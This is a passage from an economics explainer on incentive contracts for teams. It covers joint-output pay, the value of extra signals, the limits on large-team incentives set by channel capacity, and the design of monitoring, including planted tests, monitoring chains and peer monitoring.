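When agents' efforts are substitutes, an agent who shirks still has a good chance of success if a colleague works, so only a large bonus will make the agent work. The principal prefers to employ only one agent. Dütting and colleagues use the same success probabilities with an effort cost of 0.25. To make both agents work, the principal would then have to promise each a bonus equal to the entire value of success, and would pay out twice that value if the project succeeded.

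If both efforts are essential, a shirker has no chance of a bonus and the principal pays no rent. But this result requires that shirking always causes failure. Suppose instead that each agent makes one part of a product, and the product works only if every part does. A part works 90% of the time if its maker worked and 50% of the time otherwise. An agent who shirks keeps five ninths of the chance of a bonus, so the principal must pay every agent an average of 2.25 times the cost of effort. This multiple stays the same as more agents join, whereas in the additive project it equals the number of working agents. The benefit of monitoring therefore depends on how efforts combine. *Combinatorial agency* also finds this, with perfect substitution and perfect complementarity as the two extremes.

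Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, in *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, identify cases in which a principal gains by asking agents to do less, even though their extra effort costs nothing. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.6 if a paid agent works alone, 0.2 if a volunteer works alone and 0.62 if both work. The paid agent's effort costs 0.1. Without the volunteer, the principal needs to promise the paid agent a share of 0.17 and gains 0.50. If the volunteer helps, the paid agent has a 20% chance of receiving the share without working, so the principal needs to promise 0.24. The volunteer raises the probability of success by only 0.02, and the principal's gain falls to 0.47.

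When agents differ, the principal also has to decide whom to motivate. Paying one agent can change how much the others need to be paid, so picking the agents with the best individual records may not work. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024) link the best contract to a measure of how strongly each agent's work complements that of productive colleagues. A less skilled agent who makes several good colleagues more productive may therefore deserve a strong incentive.

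A cheap contract may exist that the principal cannot find, because finding the best group can be hard even for a principal who knows every cost and probability. Dütting and colleagues show that the problem is already NP-hard when efforts add up, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In that case, a fast method can still get as close to the best contract as the principal likes. For a broad class of substitutes, fast methods can guarantee only some fixed fraction of the best gain. For complements, Dütting and colleagues report a result by Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues that rules out even that guarantee, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

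### Signals worth adding

A principal can reduce these costs by basing pay on something in addition to the joint output. Holmstrom's 1979 paper gives a precise test for whether another signal helps. If x is the output, y the signal and a the agent's effort, the signal is worthless when the joint probability of x and y has the form

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

Effort appears in this formula only alongside x, so someone who knows the output learns nothing more about effort from y. In any other case, y has value, and a contract that uses it can make both the principal and the agent better off. Steven Shavell reached the same result independently.

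A second, independent stock count passes the test even though it doesn't observe anyone's work separately, because it reduces recording error and so makes total output a better guide to effort. A photocopy of the first count fails because it only repeats what that count shows. A signal can also help by revealing luck. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman maintains a machine that may break down because of a part outside his control. If the principal can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when it was the one he couldn't control.

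By the same reasoning, another team's results are useful if both teams face the same market. Holmstrom's 1982 paper on teams concludes that competition between agents has no value in itself and helps only by revealing information. If the teams' luck were unrelated, a contest would make each team's pay depend on its rival's luck without giving the principal any information about effort.

Holmstrom shows that even a very noisy signal can do more good than harm, provided that the principal can collect and use it for free. Tying pay to the signal makes pay riskier, but when the signal's weight is very small, the added risk is proportional to the square of the weight, while the improvement in incentives is proportional to the weight itself, so a small enough weight always helps.

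The gain can still be tiny. The team of four in the first table achieves 50% of the ideal surplus. A signal with a correlation of 0.5 with the team's luck would let the principal remove a quarter of the noise variance from pay, raising that share to 57%. A signal with a correlation of 0.1 would raise it only to 50.3%, so almost any cost of collecting that signal would cancel the benefit.

Holmstrom also notes that a signal may not help if the principal can use only certain kinds of contract. For instance, an inspector might report that this month's record is unusually unreliable. It would then be best to make pay depend less on that month's record, but a contract with fixed weights on the record and the report doesn't allow this.

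The result also assumes agents will play the equilibrium the principal wants. In the row of the two-agent table where efforts are complements, a share of 0.20 is enough if each agent expects the other to work. If they expect each other to shirk, neither will work. The principal can rule this out by promising one agent 0.20 and the other slightly more than 0.40, which is enough to make the second agent work regardless. But this reduces the principal's gain from 0.45 to just under 0.30.

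Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022), in *Monitoring Team Members*, study a firm that faces this problem and can measure both individual and team performance. If the workers trusted one another to work, the firm would minimize rents by using both measures. But a worker who is offered a team bonus has to worry about what the others will do. They find that the firm typically pays some workers only for their individual performance, even though the team's result contains further information about their effort.

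## How does team size limit rewards based on a noisy group result?

A bonus for reaching a group target motivates a member only to the extent that the member's work could decide whether the group reaches it. Economists call a member's chance of deciding the outcome the *pivotal probability*. In a large team where luck affects each member's work independently, this probability is small, so the bonus has to be large to motivate them.

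### The chance of deciding the result

Suppose each of n members has a task that succeeds with probability 0.8 if the member works and 0.6 if the member shirks. The tasks succeed or fail independently. The principal pays every member the same bonus if at least 0.8n tasks succeed, which is the expected number when everyone works.

In a team of 100, one member's task decides the result only if exactly 79 of the other 99 tasks succeed. With fewer, the team misses the target whatever this member does, and with more, it reaches the target anyway. When everyone in a team of n works, the number of successes has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 × n), or 0.4√n. The probability of any one number near the middle of the bell curve is about 0.4 divided by this standard deviation, or about 1/√n.

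Working raises the probability that the member's own task succeeds by 0.2, so it raises the probability of the bonus by only 0.2/√n. The bonus must therefore be at least 5√n times the cost of effort. The table gives all payments as multiples of that cost.

| Team size | Pivotal probability | Smallest bonus that motivates a member | Average bonus paid if everyone works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
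| 100 | 0.10 | 50 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 500 | 250 |

If the principal could see who succeeded and paid each member for their own success, a bonus of 5 would be enough in a team of any size and would cost 4 per member on average.

Like the group penalties described earlier, these bonuses motivate effort only if members expect each other to work. If the other 99 members of a team of 100 shirk, the chance that exactly 79 of them succeed is about 1 in 70,000.

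A cleverer yes-or-no test can't do much better. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) reports a result by al-Najjar and Smorodinsky for cases where each member's result always involves some luck. For any signal with two possible values, the average pivotal probability is at most of order 1/√n, and a simple comparison of two counts achieves that order.

The difficulty comes from size and individual luck together. Suppose a member who works always succeeds, while a shirker succeeds with probability 0.8. The principal can then make the bonus conditional on all n tasks succeeding. A member who shirks loses the bonus with probability 0.2 whatever the team's size, so a bonus of 5 is enough to motivate each member even in a team of 10,000. With the original probabilities, the same target would be useless, because the other 99 members of a team of 100 would all succeed only about once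 in 4 billion attempts.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, make the same point with a signal that shows only whether anyone failed to cooperate. If chance does not affect what members do, this signal gives each of them as strong an incentive as working alone would.

### How much a richer signal can help

A principal might hope to do better with a signal that has more than two values. Sugaya and Wolitzky set a limit on this for any signal and any way of using it. In their model:

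- Each member's action and luck produce an individual outcome, such as success or failure. Luck is independent across members, and every outcome has a probability of at least p whatever the member does. In the example above, p is 0.2.
- The principal sees a signal that depends only on these outcomes. It might be a yes or no, a total or a full list.
- Each member receives a reward between 0 and w. Different members can receive different rewards for the same signal.

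The signal's *channel capacity*, C, is the most that seeing the signal can reduce the principal's uncertainty about the individual outcomes. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit. An exact count of successes among 10,000 members has 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 13 bits. A full list of who succeeded could carry nearly 10,000 bits.

The result concerns what members could gain by ignoring the principal's wishes and acting in their own immediate interest. In any equilibrium, the average of this gain across the team is at most

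(1 − 2p) · w · √(2C/(pn)),

with C in natural units, in which one bit is about 0.69. If w²C/n is small, members do almost nothing that they wouldn't have done without the rewards. Economists call such behavior approximately myopic.

In the example, a member who shirks saves the cost of effort, so everyone will work only if the formula comes to at least that cost. For a yes-or-no signal, this means w must be at least about 0.6√n times the cost, which is 6 times for a team of 100 and 63 times for a team of 10,000. The group bonus in the example must be 50 and 500 times the cost. The limit is lower because it covers every situation with this much luck, including ones in which effort makes a bigger difference. Both the limit and the required bonus grow with √n.

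The proof has three steps:

1. A member's action can affect the signal only through that member's outcome. If shirking changes the probabilities of different signals a lot, the signal must therefore contain a lot of information about that outcome. More precisely, the change is at most proportional to the square root of the information.
2. Because the outcomes are independent, the information about each member's outcome adds up to no more than C. The average member's share is at most C/n.
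3. The incentive is at most w times the change in probabilities, so on average it is at most proportional to w√(C/n).

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that, apart from a constant that depends on p, no tighter limit is possible. Their proof uses a scheme that bases each member's reward only on a weak signal about that member. In the example, an accurate check of 1% of the members, chosen at random, provides about as much information as a report on every member that is right 56% of the time. To motivate everyone with the check, the principal must offer 500 times the cost of effort to a member who is checked and found to have succeeded. With the weak reports, a reward of about 42 times the cost of effort is enough, but the principal pays it far more often. Average pay per member is therefore about 23 times the cost of effort, compared with 4 times under the check. A principal who can't offer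 large rewards should prefer weak information about everyone, while one who wants to keep average pay low should prefer the occasional accurate check.

The 2023 paper applies this limit to a manager's span of control, meaning the number of people the manager can supervise directly. A manager who can extract at most C bits about their performance can motivate on the order of C people with bounded rewards. The number of people per bit depends heavily on the size of the rewards. In the example, one bit is enough for about 100 people if the largest reward is 42 times the cost of effort, but for only about one person if it is 5 times the cost, because the manager must then know each person's outcome exactly.

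### Why punishing only terrible results doesn't help

If every member must receive the same reward, the best scheme uses only two rewards, the highest and the lowest possible, and one yes-or-no signal is enough to choose between them. Extra information has no value, so even a principal with a complete list of who succeeded would use it only to check whether the number of successes had reached a target. The highest reward must still grow with √n, as in the table above.

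That growth may be manageable if the principal can raise fixed pay to offset the average penalty. But even when everybody works, the team misses a target of 0.8n almost half the time. In a team of 100, each member would lose 50 times the cost of effort for each miss, or 22 times that cost on average. If nobody can return this money, the principal needs a test that teams rarely fail when everybody works.

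A lenient target with a harsh penalty worked well for the team of four in the previous section. The table shows what happens in larger teams if an honest member's average penalty can't exceed five times the cost of effort.

| Team size | Penalty with a target of 0.8n | Average paid by an honest member | Target that keeps the average below 5 | Penalty with that target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26 | 10 | 17 | 94 |
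| 100 | 50 | 22 | 65 | 33,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 47 | 257 | 60 trillion |

Lowering the target makes honest failures rarer, but it also makes it rarer for one member to decide the result. The average penalty depends on the ratio of these two probabilities. Suppose the target is z standard deviations below the expected number of successes. If φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ the area below a given point, the penalty must satisfy

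penalty × 0.2 × φ(z)/(0.4√n) ≥ cost of effort,

penalty × Φ(−z) ≤ 5 × cost of effort.

Dividing the first condition by the second gives φ(z)/Φ(−z) ≥ 0.4√n. The left side is close to z when z is large, so z must grow in proportion to √n. It is about 4 for a team of 100 and about 8 for a team of 400. The target must therefore stay a fixed percentage below the expected number of successes as the team grows. The chance that a large team misses this target through bad luck shrinks exponentially with n, and so does the chance that one member's task decides whether the team meets it. The penalty must grow exponentially to compensate.

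Sugaya and Wolitzky prove the general result for rewards that have a limited average. If all members receive the same reward, or rewards that always move in proportion to one another, the maximum reward w must grow almost exponentially with n. Behavior is approximately myopic whenever exp(n^(1−ρ))/w is large for some ρ > 0, however small. The proof uses a prize for exceptionally good results, but the arithmetic is the same for a penalty after exceptionally bad ones.

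If rewards or penalties could grow slightly faster than exponentially with team size, some collective scheme would work, provided each member's outcome is a reliable enough guide to their action. In the example, the principal could punish the team only if every task failed. An honest member's average loss would then equal the cost of effort, but the penalty would have to be 5ⁿ times that cost, where n is the team size. For a team of 25, that is about 300,000 trillion times the cost of effort.

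### Groups that keep working together

People who work together for a long time can also reward and punish one another through their future behavior. Economists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choices in every period. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of payoff received next period, so patient players have a δ close to 1. The discount rate is 1 − δ.

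Group size needn't matter here if everyone sees what everyone else does. Wolitzky explains that a player who would gain d by shirking today, and would then lose L in every later period, prefers to cooperate if d ≤ δL/(1 − δ), a condition that doesn't include the number of players. Folk theorems, the best-known results about repeated games, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes, and many of them allow for imperfect information. But they usually hold group size fixed while patience increases.

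Anti-folk theorems give conditions under which cooperation fails. Early versions by Green in 1980 and Sabourian in 1990 dealt with groups in which only aggregate behavior mattered. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) extended the argument to games in which one large player observes each of many small players separately, but with noise. If the large player's number of possible actions stays limited as the group grows, the equilibria approach those of a game in which each small player is negligible. Separate records are therefore not enough to sustain cooperation if the large player can't respond to them in enough different ways.

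Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, use a measure from computer science called differential privacy. A signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if a change in one player's action can change the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus γ. If payoffs in each period lie between 0 and 1, players can never sacrifice more than

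(δ/(1 − δ)) × (ε + γ)

in a single period for the sake of future rewards. For instance, a public report on 10 randomly chosen members out of 1,000 has ε = 0 and γ = 0.01. At δ = 0.9, it can motivate a sacrifice of at most 0.09. At δ = 0.99, the limit rises to 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. The same theorem covers a noisy count of how many players chose each action, and a market price that reveals only roughly how much all firms produced. It also has a welcome side, which Pai and colleagues point out: it rules out bad outcomes that players could otherwise sustain by threatening one another.

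These theorems mostly describe what happens as the group grows while patience stays fixed. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, let the number of players, their patience and the information about them all change together. In the version of April 2026, they show that cooperation is impossible if

(1 − δ)n/C

is large, where C is the channel capacity of the signal in each period. The average sacrifice that players make for future rewards is at most of order √(C/((1 − δ)n)). If the signal doesn't become more informative, a group ten times as large therefore needs a discount rate about ten times lower to preserve the same limit.

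This is the one-off result with a maximum reward of 1/√(1 − δ). The future is worth about 1/(1 − δ) periods, but the maximum reward is smaller because a single period rarely decides what happens later. With a discount rate of 1%, a group might review a member's record every 100 periods and punish the member if it is bad. If each period's result involves luck, any one period has only about a 1/10 chance of deciding the review. The review can put the value of about 100 periods at stake, but shirking once risks only about 10 of them. Earlier results came from analysing each period separately, which left out this effect, so they ruled out cooperation only when (1 − δ)²n was large compared with the information.

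How restrictive the condition is depends on what people can see. Sugaya and Wolitzky list a market price, a team's output and the level of use of a shared resource as signals whose capacity may stay the same as the group grows. Rating systems that keep a separate record for each seller become more informative as the group grows, as do arrangements in which people work in pairs and each observes a partner.

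**Random auditing** nearly reaches the limit. In each period, an audit reveals each member's outcome to everyone with a fixed probability, independently of who else is audited. Cooperation becomes possible as (1 − δ)n log(n)/C approaches zero. This differs from the condition for failure by a factor of log n, which is about 9 for a group of 10,000. Sugaya and Wolitzky don't know exactly what happens between the two conditions.

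The proof divides time into blocks whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − δ). Each audit adds to or subtracts from a member's personal account, and the balances determine how the group treats its members in the next block. If audits are rare, each one must change the account by a large amount. Over a long block, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the group can usually treat members as their balances require. Occasionally, one account becomes so large that the group can't change it further, and the scheme has to stop until the next block. With n accounts, at least one is more likely to reach this limit, and the factor of log n provides the extra room to prevent it. Each account depends only on its owner's audits, so nobody can gain by pushing a colleague's account to its limit.

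Collective punishment does much worse. In a price war, for example, a group of firms that suspects cheating stops cooperating altogether. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation fails under such schemes unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to n, and better information doesn't change this. In a one-off contract, the principal might be able to return the average penalty to the members. But a group that punishes itself by ending cooperation loses the value of that cooperation, so the limit on the average penalty applies automatically.

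The penalties in the last table show how much patience this requires. Suppose the difference between a member's best and worst payoffs in one period is five times the cost of effort. The average penalty can't exceed 5, and no single penalty can exceed 5/(1 − δ). A team of 25 could then sustain effort with a collective penalty if the future were worth about 19 periods. If each period is a day, a team of 100 would need about 6,500 periods, or 18 years, and a team of 400 would need about 33 billion years.

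Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast this with a cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. The cartel monitors its members' sales and can fine rule-breakers, impound their syrup or eventually seize their farms. Fear of a price war doesn't appear to be why the producers cooperate. The example fits the theory, but Sugaya and Wolitzky say its prediction about individual and collective sanctions in large groups still needs systematic testing.

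The two versions of their work contain different results:

| Result | 2023 working paper | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on one-off rewards, and proof that it is tight | Theorems 1 and 2 | Not included |
| Limit on equal or proportional one-off rewards | Theorem 3 | Not included |
| Limit on cooperation in repeated games | Theorem 4 | Theorem 1 |
| Conditions that make cooperation possible, including random auditing | Theorem 5, with a general version in Theorem 7 | Theorem 2 |
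| Failure of collective punishment in repeated games | Theorem 6 | Theorem 3 |

The 2023 paper's version of random auditing checks a fixed number of members in each period.

### When the assumptions fail

These limits depend on members' luck being independent. Suppose each member succeeds with probability 0.8 when working and 0.6 when shirking, but everyone shares the same good and bad days. On a good day, which has probability 0.8, everyone who works succeeds and a shirker succeeds three times out of four. On a bad day, everyone fails. A total strictly between 0 and n then proves that somebody shirked. The principal can impose a penalty of 5 on everyone after such a total, which deters each member from shirking in a team of any size and never punishes a team in which everyone works.

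The theory partly covers cases between these extremes. If luck is independent between groups of K people but not within them, the 2026 version replaces C with KC. This changes little when K is small, but when K equals n, the limit no longer depends on the size of the team, so it doesn't rule out cooperation in a large team or guarantee it. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open whether some version of their results holds under a weaker form of independence.

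The limit on rewards matters just as much. Without one, a principal could use a version of the linear contract from the previous section and pay every member 5 times the cost of effort for each success anywhere in the team. Each member would then have enough reason to work, whatever the team's size. But in a team of 100, each member's pay would range from 0 to 500 times the cost of effort and average 400 before any entry fee. If the principal had to keep pay between 0 and 50 and raised it evenly with the number of successes, each success would earn a member only 0.5, a tenth of the incentive needed. A single bonus of 50 for reaching the target would be just enough.

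Cooperation in repeated games also requires that no member gain too much from cheating once. Suppose firms agree to charge a high price, but any one of them can win the whole market by charging slightly less. If the market grows in proportion to the number of firms, so does the gain from undercutting the others. Random auditing may then fail even when its condition on patience and information holds.

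The limits also apply to the average member, so a few members can still have strong incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate this with one seller who can provide high or low quality and many buyers who decide whether to buy. The buyers are happy to buy if they expect high quality, so only the seller has a reason to cheat. One bit of information per period about the quality delivered can support cooperation with any number of buyers, if the seller is moderately patient and rarely delivers low quality by accident. So in a large team where most people have little to gain by shirking, the principal may need to monitor only the few who have a lot to gain.

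## When should monitoring individuals replace pay for the joint result?

A principal should pay each member for individual work instead of the joint result when the errors and cost of measuring that work do less harm than the luck that all the other members add to the joint result. Each new member adds more luck, so the case for monitoring usually gets stronger as the team grows.

Monitoring usually changes what pay depends on, but doesn't make pay fixed. If the principal sees only a noisy measurement of each member's work, members must still earn more when the measurement is good. Fixed pay and direct instructions are enough only if the principal can observe effort well enough to catch and dismiss anyone who ignores the instructions.

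### A break-even rule

In the linear contract described earlier, the best slope is 1/(1 + rcV), which is also the fraction of the ideal surplus that the team achieves. The same formula applies to any record that rises by one unit when the member's effort does, so it can compare two ways of paying:

- The joint record contains everyone's luck. If each member's luck has variance s² and there is no recording error, V = ns².
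- An individual record contains one member's luck and an error in measuring that member's work. If the error has variance m², V = s² + m².

When individual measurement is free, it is therefore better if

(n − 1)s² > m².

The principal should pay each member for individual work rather than the joint result if the combined luck of the member's n − 1 colleagues varies more than the error in measuring that member's work. Both measures include the member's own luck, so it doesn't affect the choice.

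If measurement costs a fraction k of the ideal surplus per member, the condition becomes

1/(1 + rc(s² + m²)) − k > 1/(1 + rcns²).

Suppose rcs² = 0.25, as in the earlier example, and rcm² = 0.75. Individual pay then achieves half of the ideal surplus. Joint-output pay also achieves half in a team of four, but less in a larger team. If measurement costs a tenth of the ideal surplus per member, individual pay achieves 40% after that cost, which is more than joint-output pay achieves only if the team has more than six members.

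| Measurement error, rcm² | Share of ideal surplus under individual pay, before its cost | Team size above which it is better, if free | Team size above which it is better, at a cost of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.75 | 0.33 | 8 | 13 |
| 3.75 | 0.20 | 16 | 36 |
| 8.75 | 0.10 | 36 | never |

The cost matters most when the measurement is poor. In the last row, it cancels the whole benefit, so individual pay can't do better than pay for the joint result in a team of any size.

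The principal can base pay on both records. In the team of four with rcm² = 0.75, paying on either record alone achieves 50% of the ideal surplus, but weighting them equally achieves 62%. The errors in the individual record are independent of the colleagues' luck, so the two partly cancel out. The principal could reach 64% by also using the colleagues' individual records to remove some of their luck from the total.

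In the team of four, measuring individuals at a cost of a tenth is therefore already worthwhile as an addition to the joint record, raising the net share from 50% to 52%, but not as a replacement for it. In a team of 16, the best contract puts five-sixths of the weight on the individual record. It achieves 53%, compared with 50% for pay based on the individual record alone, so the joint record adds little.

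A second measure can also help partners who have no outside principal and must divide everything they produce. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, considers two partners whose efforts, e₁ and e₂, add up to their output, and who also have a measure e₁ + γe₂. He shows that the measure is useful unless γ = 1, when it only repeats the output. If γ = 0, the measure equals the first partner's effort, so the partners can pay the first partner e₁ and give the second the rest, e₂. Each then receives the full value of their own effort, and the payments add up to the output.

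### Work that the measurement misses

An individual measurement can be precise but still a poor basis for pay, because members may raise it without doing useful work. In Holmstrom's model, a member can add an amount m to the measurement, for instance by cutting quality, at a private cost of λm²/2. If pay rises by b for each unit of the measurement, the member chooses effort b/c and manipulation b/λ. Raising b increases both in the same proportion.

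Adding manipulation to the linear contract changes the best slope to

b = 1/(1 + c/λ + rcV).

The possibility of manipulation thus lowers the surplus just as noise does. If manipulation costs as much as real work, c/λ is 1. The individual record in the example then yields a third of the ideal surplus instead of half, and a principal who can measure for free should use that record alone only in teams of more than eight. That threshold assumes that nobody can manipulate the joint record.

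Help between colleagues changes the comparison more. Suppose each member can also help others. Helping is as hard as a member's own work and adds as much to the joint output, but it doesn't appear in the helper's individual record. Joint-output pay rewards both activities. Under individual pay, members don't help each other, so the team achieves only a quarter of the ideal surplus, which is now twice as large. The break-even team size rises from 4 to 24, even if measurement is free.

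In this example, members can help others without doing less of their own work. When activities compete for the same time, a strong incentive for one draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem therefore affects even tasks that the principal can measure perfectly.

In Holmstrom's two-task version, effort e₁ on the first task produces √e₁, which the principal can measure exactly. Effort e₂ on the second produces e₂, but the member can manipulate its measurement by m at a cost of m²/2. The cost of effort is (e₁ + e₂)²/2. If manipulation were impossible, both pay slopes should be 1, and the member would put 0.25 units of effort into the first task and 0.75 into the second.

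With manipulation, the best slope for the second task falls to 1/2. The principal must also cut the slope for the first task to 1/2, because the member would abandon the second task if the first slope stayed at 1. Holmstrom sees this as a reason for firms to limit individual incentives, so that employees still cooperate and do other work that is hard to measure.

### Who monitors the monitor?

Alchian and Demsetz proposed in 1972 that one person should specialize in monitoring and keep whatever output is left after paying the team. This monitor, called the residual claimant, gains from every extra unit the team produces and so seems to need no supervisor. If one member of the ten-person team became the monitor, the other nine could produce the same surplus as under Holmstrom's outsider, and the team would gain if monitoring cost less than 3.55.

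Pay based on directly observed effort never punishes honest members for bad luck, as a group penalty can. But a monitor who keeps whatever is left after wages has a reason to lie, because once the members have worked, the monitor can avoid paying them by reporting that they shirked. Members who expect a false report won't work.

Concern for reputation might restrain the monitor. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, instead proposes a contract that gives a hired monitor a reason both to look and to tell the truth. His 2010 working paper of the same name gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, who checks each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays Bob a fixed wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a shortage, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting.

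Ann's solution is to take some money herself on randomly chosen nights, without telling Bob. She pays him for reporting a shortage only if she took money, and for reporting no shortage only if she didn't. Suppose that counting costs Bob 1 and that Ann takes money on one night in ten. If she pays 10 for a correctly reported shortage and 1.11 for a correct report that nothing is missing, his options are:

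| What Bob does | Average pay | After the cost of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | 2 | 1 |
| Always reports a shortage | 1 | 1 |
| Always reports no shortage | 1 | 1 |

Slightly higher payments make counting Bob's best choice. If Ann took money on only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay him 100 for finding the shortage. She must also pay more if money often goes missing for other reasons, because Bob earns nothing for reporting a real shortage on a night when she took nothing.

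The contract works the same way when the monitor watches a worker. In Rahman's model, the owner usually asks the worker to work but occasionally secretly tells the worker to shirk. The monitor earns money only if the report matches the instruction. Some output is lost when the worker shirks, but the owner could avoid this by instead asking the worker to do something harmless that the monitor would notice, such as wearing socks of a different color.

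Similar tests are common. Rahman mentions that the Transportation Security Administration adds pictures of bombs to airport X-ray screens, and that police investigators drop wallets near officers to see whether they hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, employers already know the quality of some of the images they ask workers to check.

The method can also answer Alchian and Demsetz's question without an outsider who takes part of the output. Rahman adds a second worker and has the monitor pay both. The principal sometimes secretly asks one worker to shirk, but never both. If the monitor is wrong about one worker, the monitor pays a penalty to the other, and if the monitor is wrong about both, the monitor pays each a very large amount. All payments sum to zero, and the monitor can't gain by accusing workers falsely.

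### Collusion and retaliation

Planted tests fail if the monitor learns the answers. In Rahman's example with one worker, the worker could tell the monitor about the secret instruction, and then neither would have to make any effort. Rahman shows that different payments can remove the worker's reason to reveal it voluntarily but can't stop the monitor from buying it. Adding a second worker makes it possible to design payments that also prevent such a sale.

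A principal might instead hire another monitor to check the first, and a third to check the second. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, shows why this can fail. In his model, each monitor can accuse the previous one of making a false accusation, and a monitor who finds proof can hide it in exchange for a bribe. The argument runs as follows:

1. To prevent bribery, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the fine that the guilty monitor would pay.
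2. A large reward tempts the monitor to make an accusation without investigating. To deter this, the monitor must risk a large enough fine from the next monitor in the chain.
3. The next monitor must then receive a reward at least as large as that fine. If investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, the rewards must keep growing along the chain.

Suppose rewards can't exceed ten times the cost of an investigation, and an investigation finds wrongdoing half the time. The rewards must then grow by at least 5% from one monitor to the next, so they would exceed the limit within 45 steps. A shorter chain doesn't help, because nobody checks the last monitor, who therefore has no reason to investigate. The monitor before can then lie safely, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor. With limited rewards, truthful investigation is therefore impossible if monitors care only about money.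 Strulovici takes this as evidence that institutions depend on ethical behavior.

A monitored worker can threaten the monitor instead of offering a bribe. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study workers who can credibly threaten to retaliate against a monitor likely to report them. Even a monitor who has nothing to gain from lying might then keep quiet.

### Monitoring by colleagues

Colleagues may know more than a specialist monitor, but monitoring takes time away from their own work. *Individual accountability in teams* (Marx and Squintani, 2009) describes a way to use the possibility of peer monitoring without anyone having to monitor.

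In the model, a principal sees only whether a two-member team's output is high or low, and output is high only if both members work. The principal can't punish a member for low output without proof that the member broke their own contract. Many employers face such a restriction, for example because a union agreement allows dismissal only for a specific cause. Each member can, at a cost, monitor the other and obtain proof of shirking.

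The principal orders both members to work and to monitor each other. If output is high, the principal doesn't ask whether they monitored. If output is low, any member who can't prove that the other shirked must have either shirked or failed to monitor, so the principal can punish that member for breaking the contract. Both members therefore work, and neither monitors the other.

If the principal were responsible for monitoring, it would sometimes have to actually monitor, because members would shirk if they knew it never did. Delegating monitoring to the members therefore saves money even when they are no better at it than the principal. Marx and Squintani compare this with the chipmaker Intel, which can consult team members' evaluations of one another when part of a processor fails but needn't give them much weight when the work goes well.

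The order to monitor works as a group penalty in a form the contract allows. If one member shirks, the principal punishes both, because neither has proof. The scheme also requires that bad luck never cause low output. If it could, a member who had worked and monitored would have no shirking to prove and would look just like one who had done neither. Marx and Squintani show that the scheme also fails if monitoring can wrongly show that a shirker worked.

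A noisy ranking of efforts can cope with some errors. In the two-person team from the equal-sharing example, members who don't mind risk can get efficient effort by giving a larger share to whoever ranks first. The size of that share depends on how sensitive the ranking is to effort:

| Effect of 0.1 more effort on the chance of ranking first | Share for first place | Share for second place |
|---|---|---|
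| 10 percentage points | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 percentage points | 75% | 25% |
| 2.5 percentage points | 100% | 0% |
| 1.25 percentage points | 150% | −50% |

In the last row, the member in second place would have to pay the winner half the value of the output, which limited liability rules out. *How to share it out* also examines when such contracts respect limited liability, and shows that a ranking can work when only one member knows how productive the project is. The team can choose shares that give this member a reason to tell the others the truth and also make everyone work efficiently.

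Suppose that in a larger team, each member's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, and the winner takes all the output. A member's average pay equals the value of their own effort, whatever the size of the team. But in a team of ten working at full effort, each member has a one-in-ten chance of receiving 10 and otherwise receives nothing. If members dislike risk, the ranking may do more harm than good.

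### Which members to monitor

A principal who wants to rule out the equilibrium in which everybody shirks may need to measure some members more accurately than others, even if all are equally skilled. This is because, in the mix of contracts that Camboni and Porcellacchia found to be best, some workers' pay depends only on their individual performance.

In the earlier example, two workers' efforts are complements and cost 0.1 each. Suppose the firm also has a report on each worker that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to luck in the project's outcome. The firm can't fine anyone.

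If the workers trust each other, a bonus that requires both a successful project and a good individual report costs about 0.104 per worker on average. To make one of them work even if the other shirks, the firm would have to raise that worker's average pay to 0.30.

It is cheaper to pay that worker for a good individual report alone, which costs about 0.113 on average. The other worker can then expect the first to work, and still receives the bonus based on both signals.

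A perfectly accurate report would reduce either worker's average pay to 0.1. That would save the firm about 0.013 on the worker paid only on the report and 0.004 on the other, so the firm gains about three times as much from monitoring the first worker more closely. Camboni and Porcellacchia find the same pattern more generally. When workers differ, the firm puts the easiest to monitor on purely individual pay.

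The workers may respond by changing how easy they are to monitor. If they trust each other to work, they prefer to be hard to monitor, because the firm must then pay them larger rents. But if the firm has to pay some of them extra to insure them against colleagues' shirking, they compete for this extra pay by making their own work more visible. In Camboni and Porcellacchia's model, this competition eliminates the extra pay. Workers would still prefer their colleagues to be hard to monitor, so a team manager who receives such pay may be a poor choice of monitor.

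### How monitoring changes the best team size

The break-even rule takes team size as given, but how many people the principal should hire also depends on what it can observe. In *The O-ring theory of the firm*, Rauh studies this for a firm where one mistake can ruin the product. The O-ring is the part that caused the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

In Rauh's model, the workers divide a fixed set of tasks equally. A larger workforce lets each person specialize in fewer tasks, which raises output if everything goes well. Each worker also becomes less likely to make a mistake, but the chance of a faultless product still falls because there are more workers who might make one. The workers dislike risk, and the firm can't fine them.

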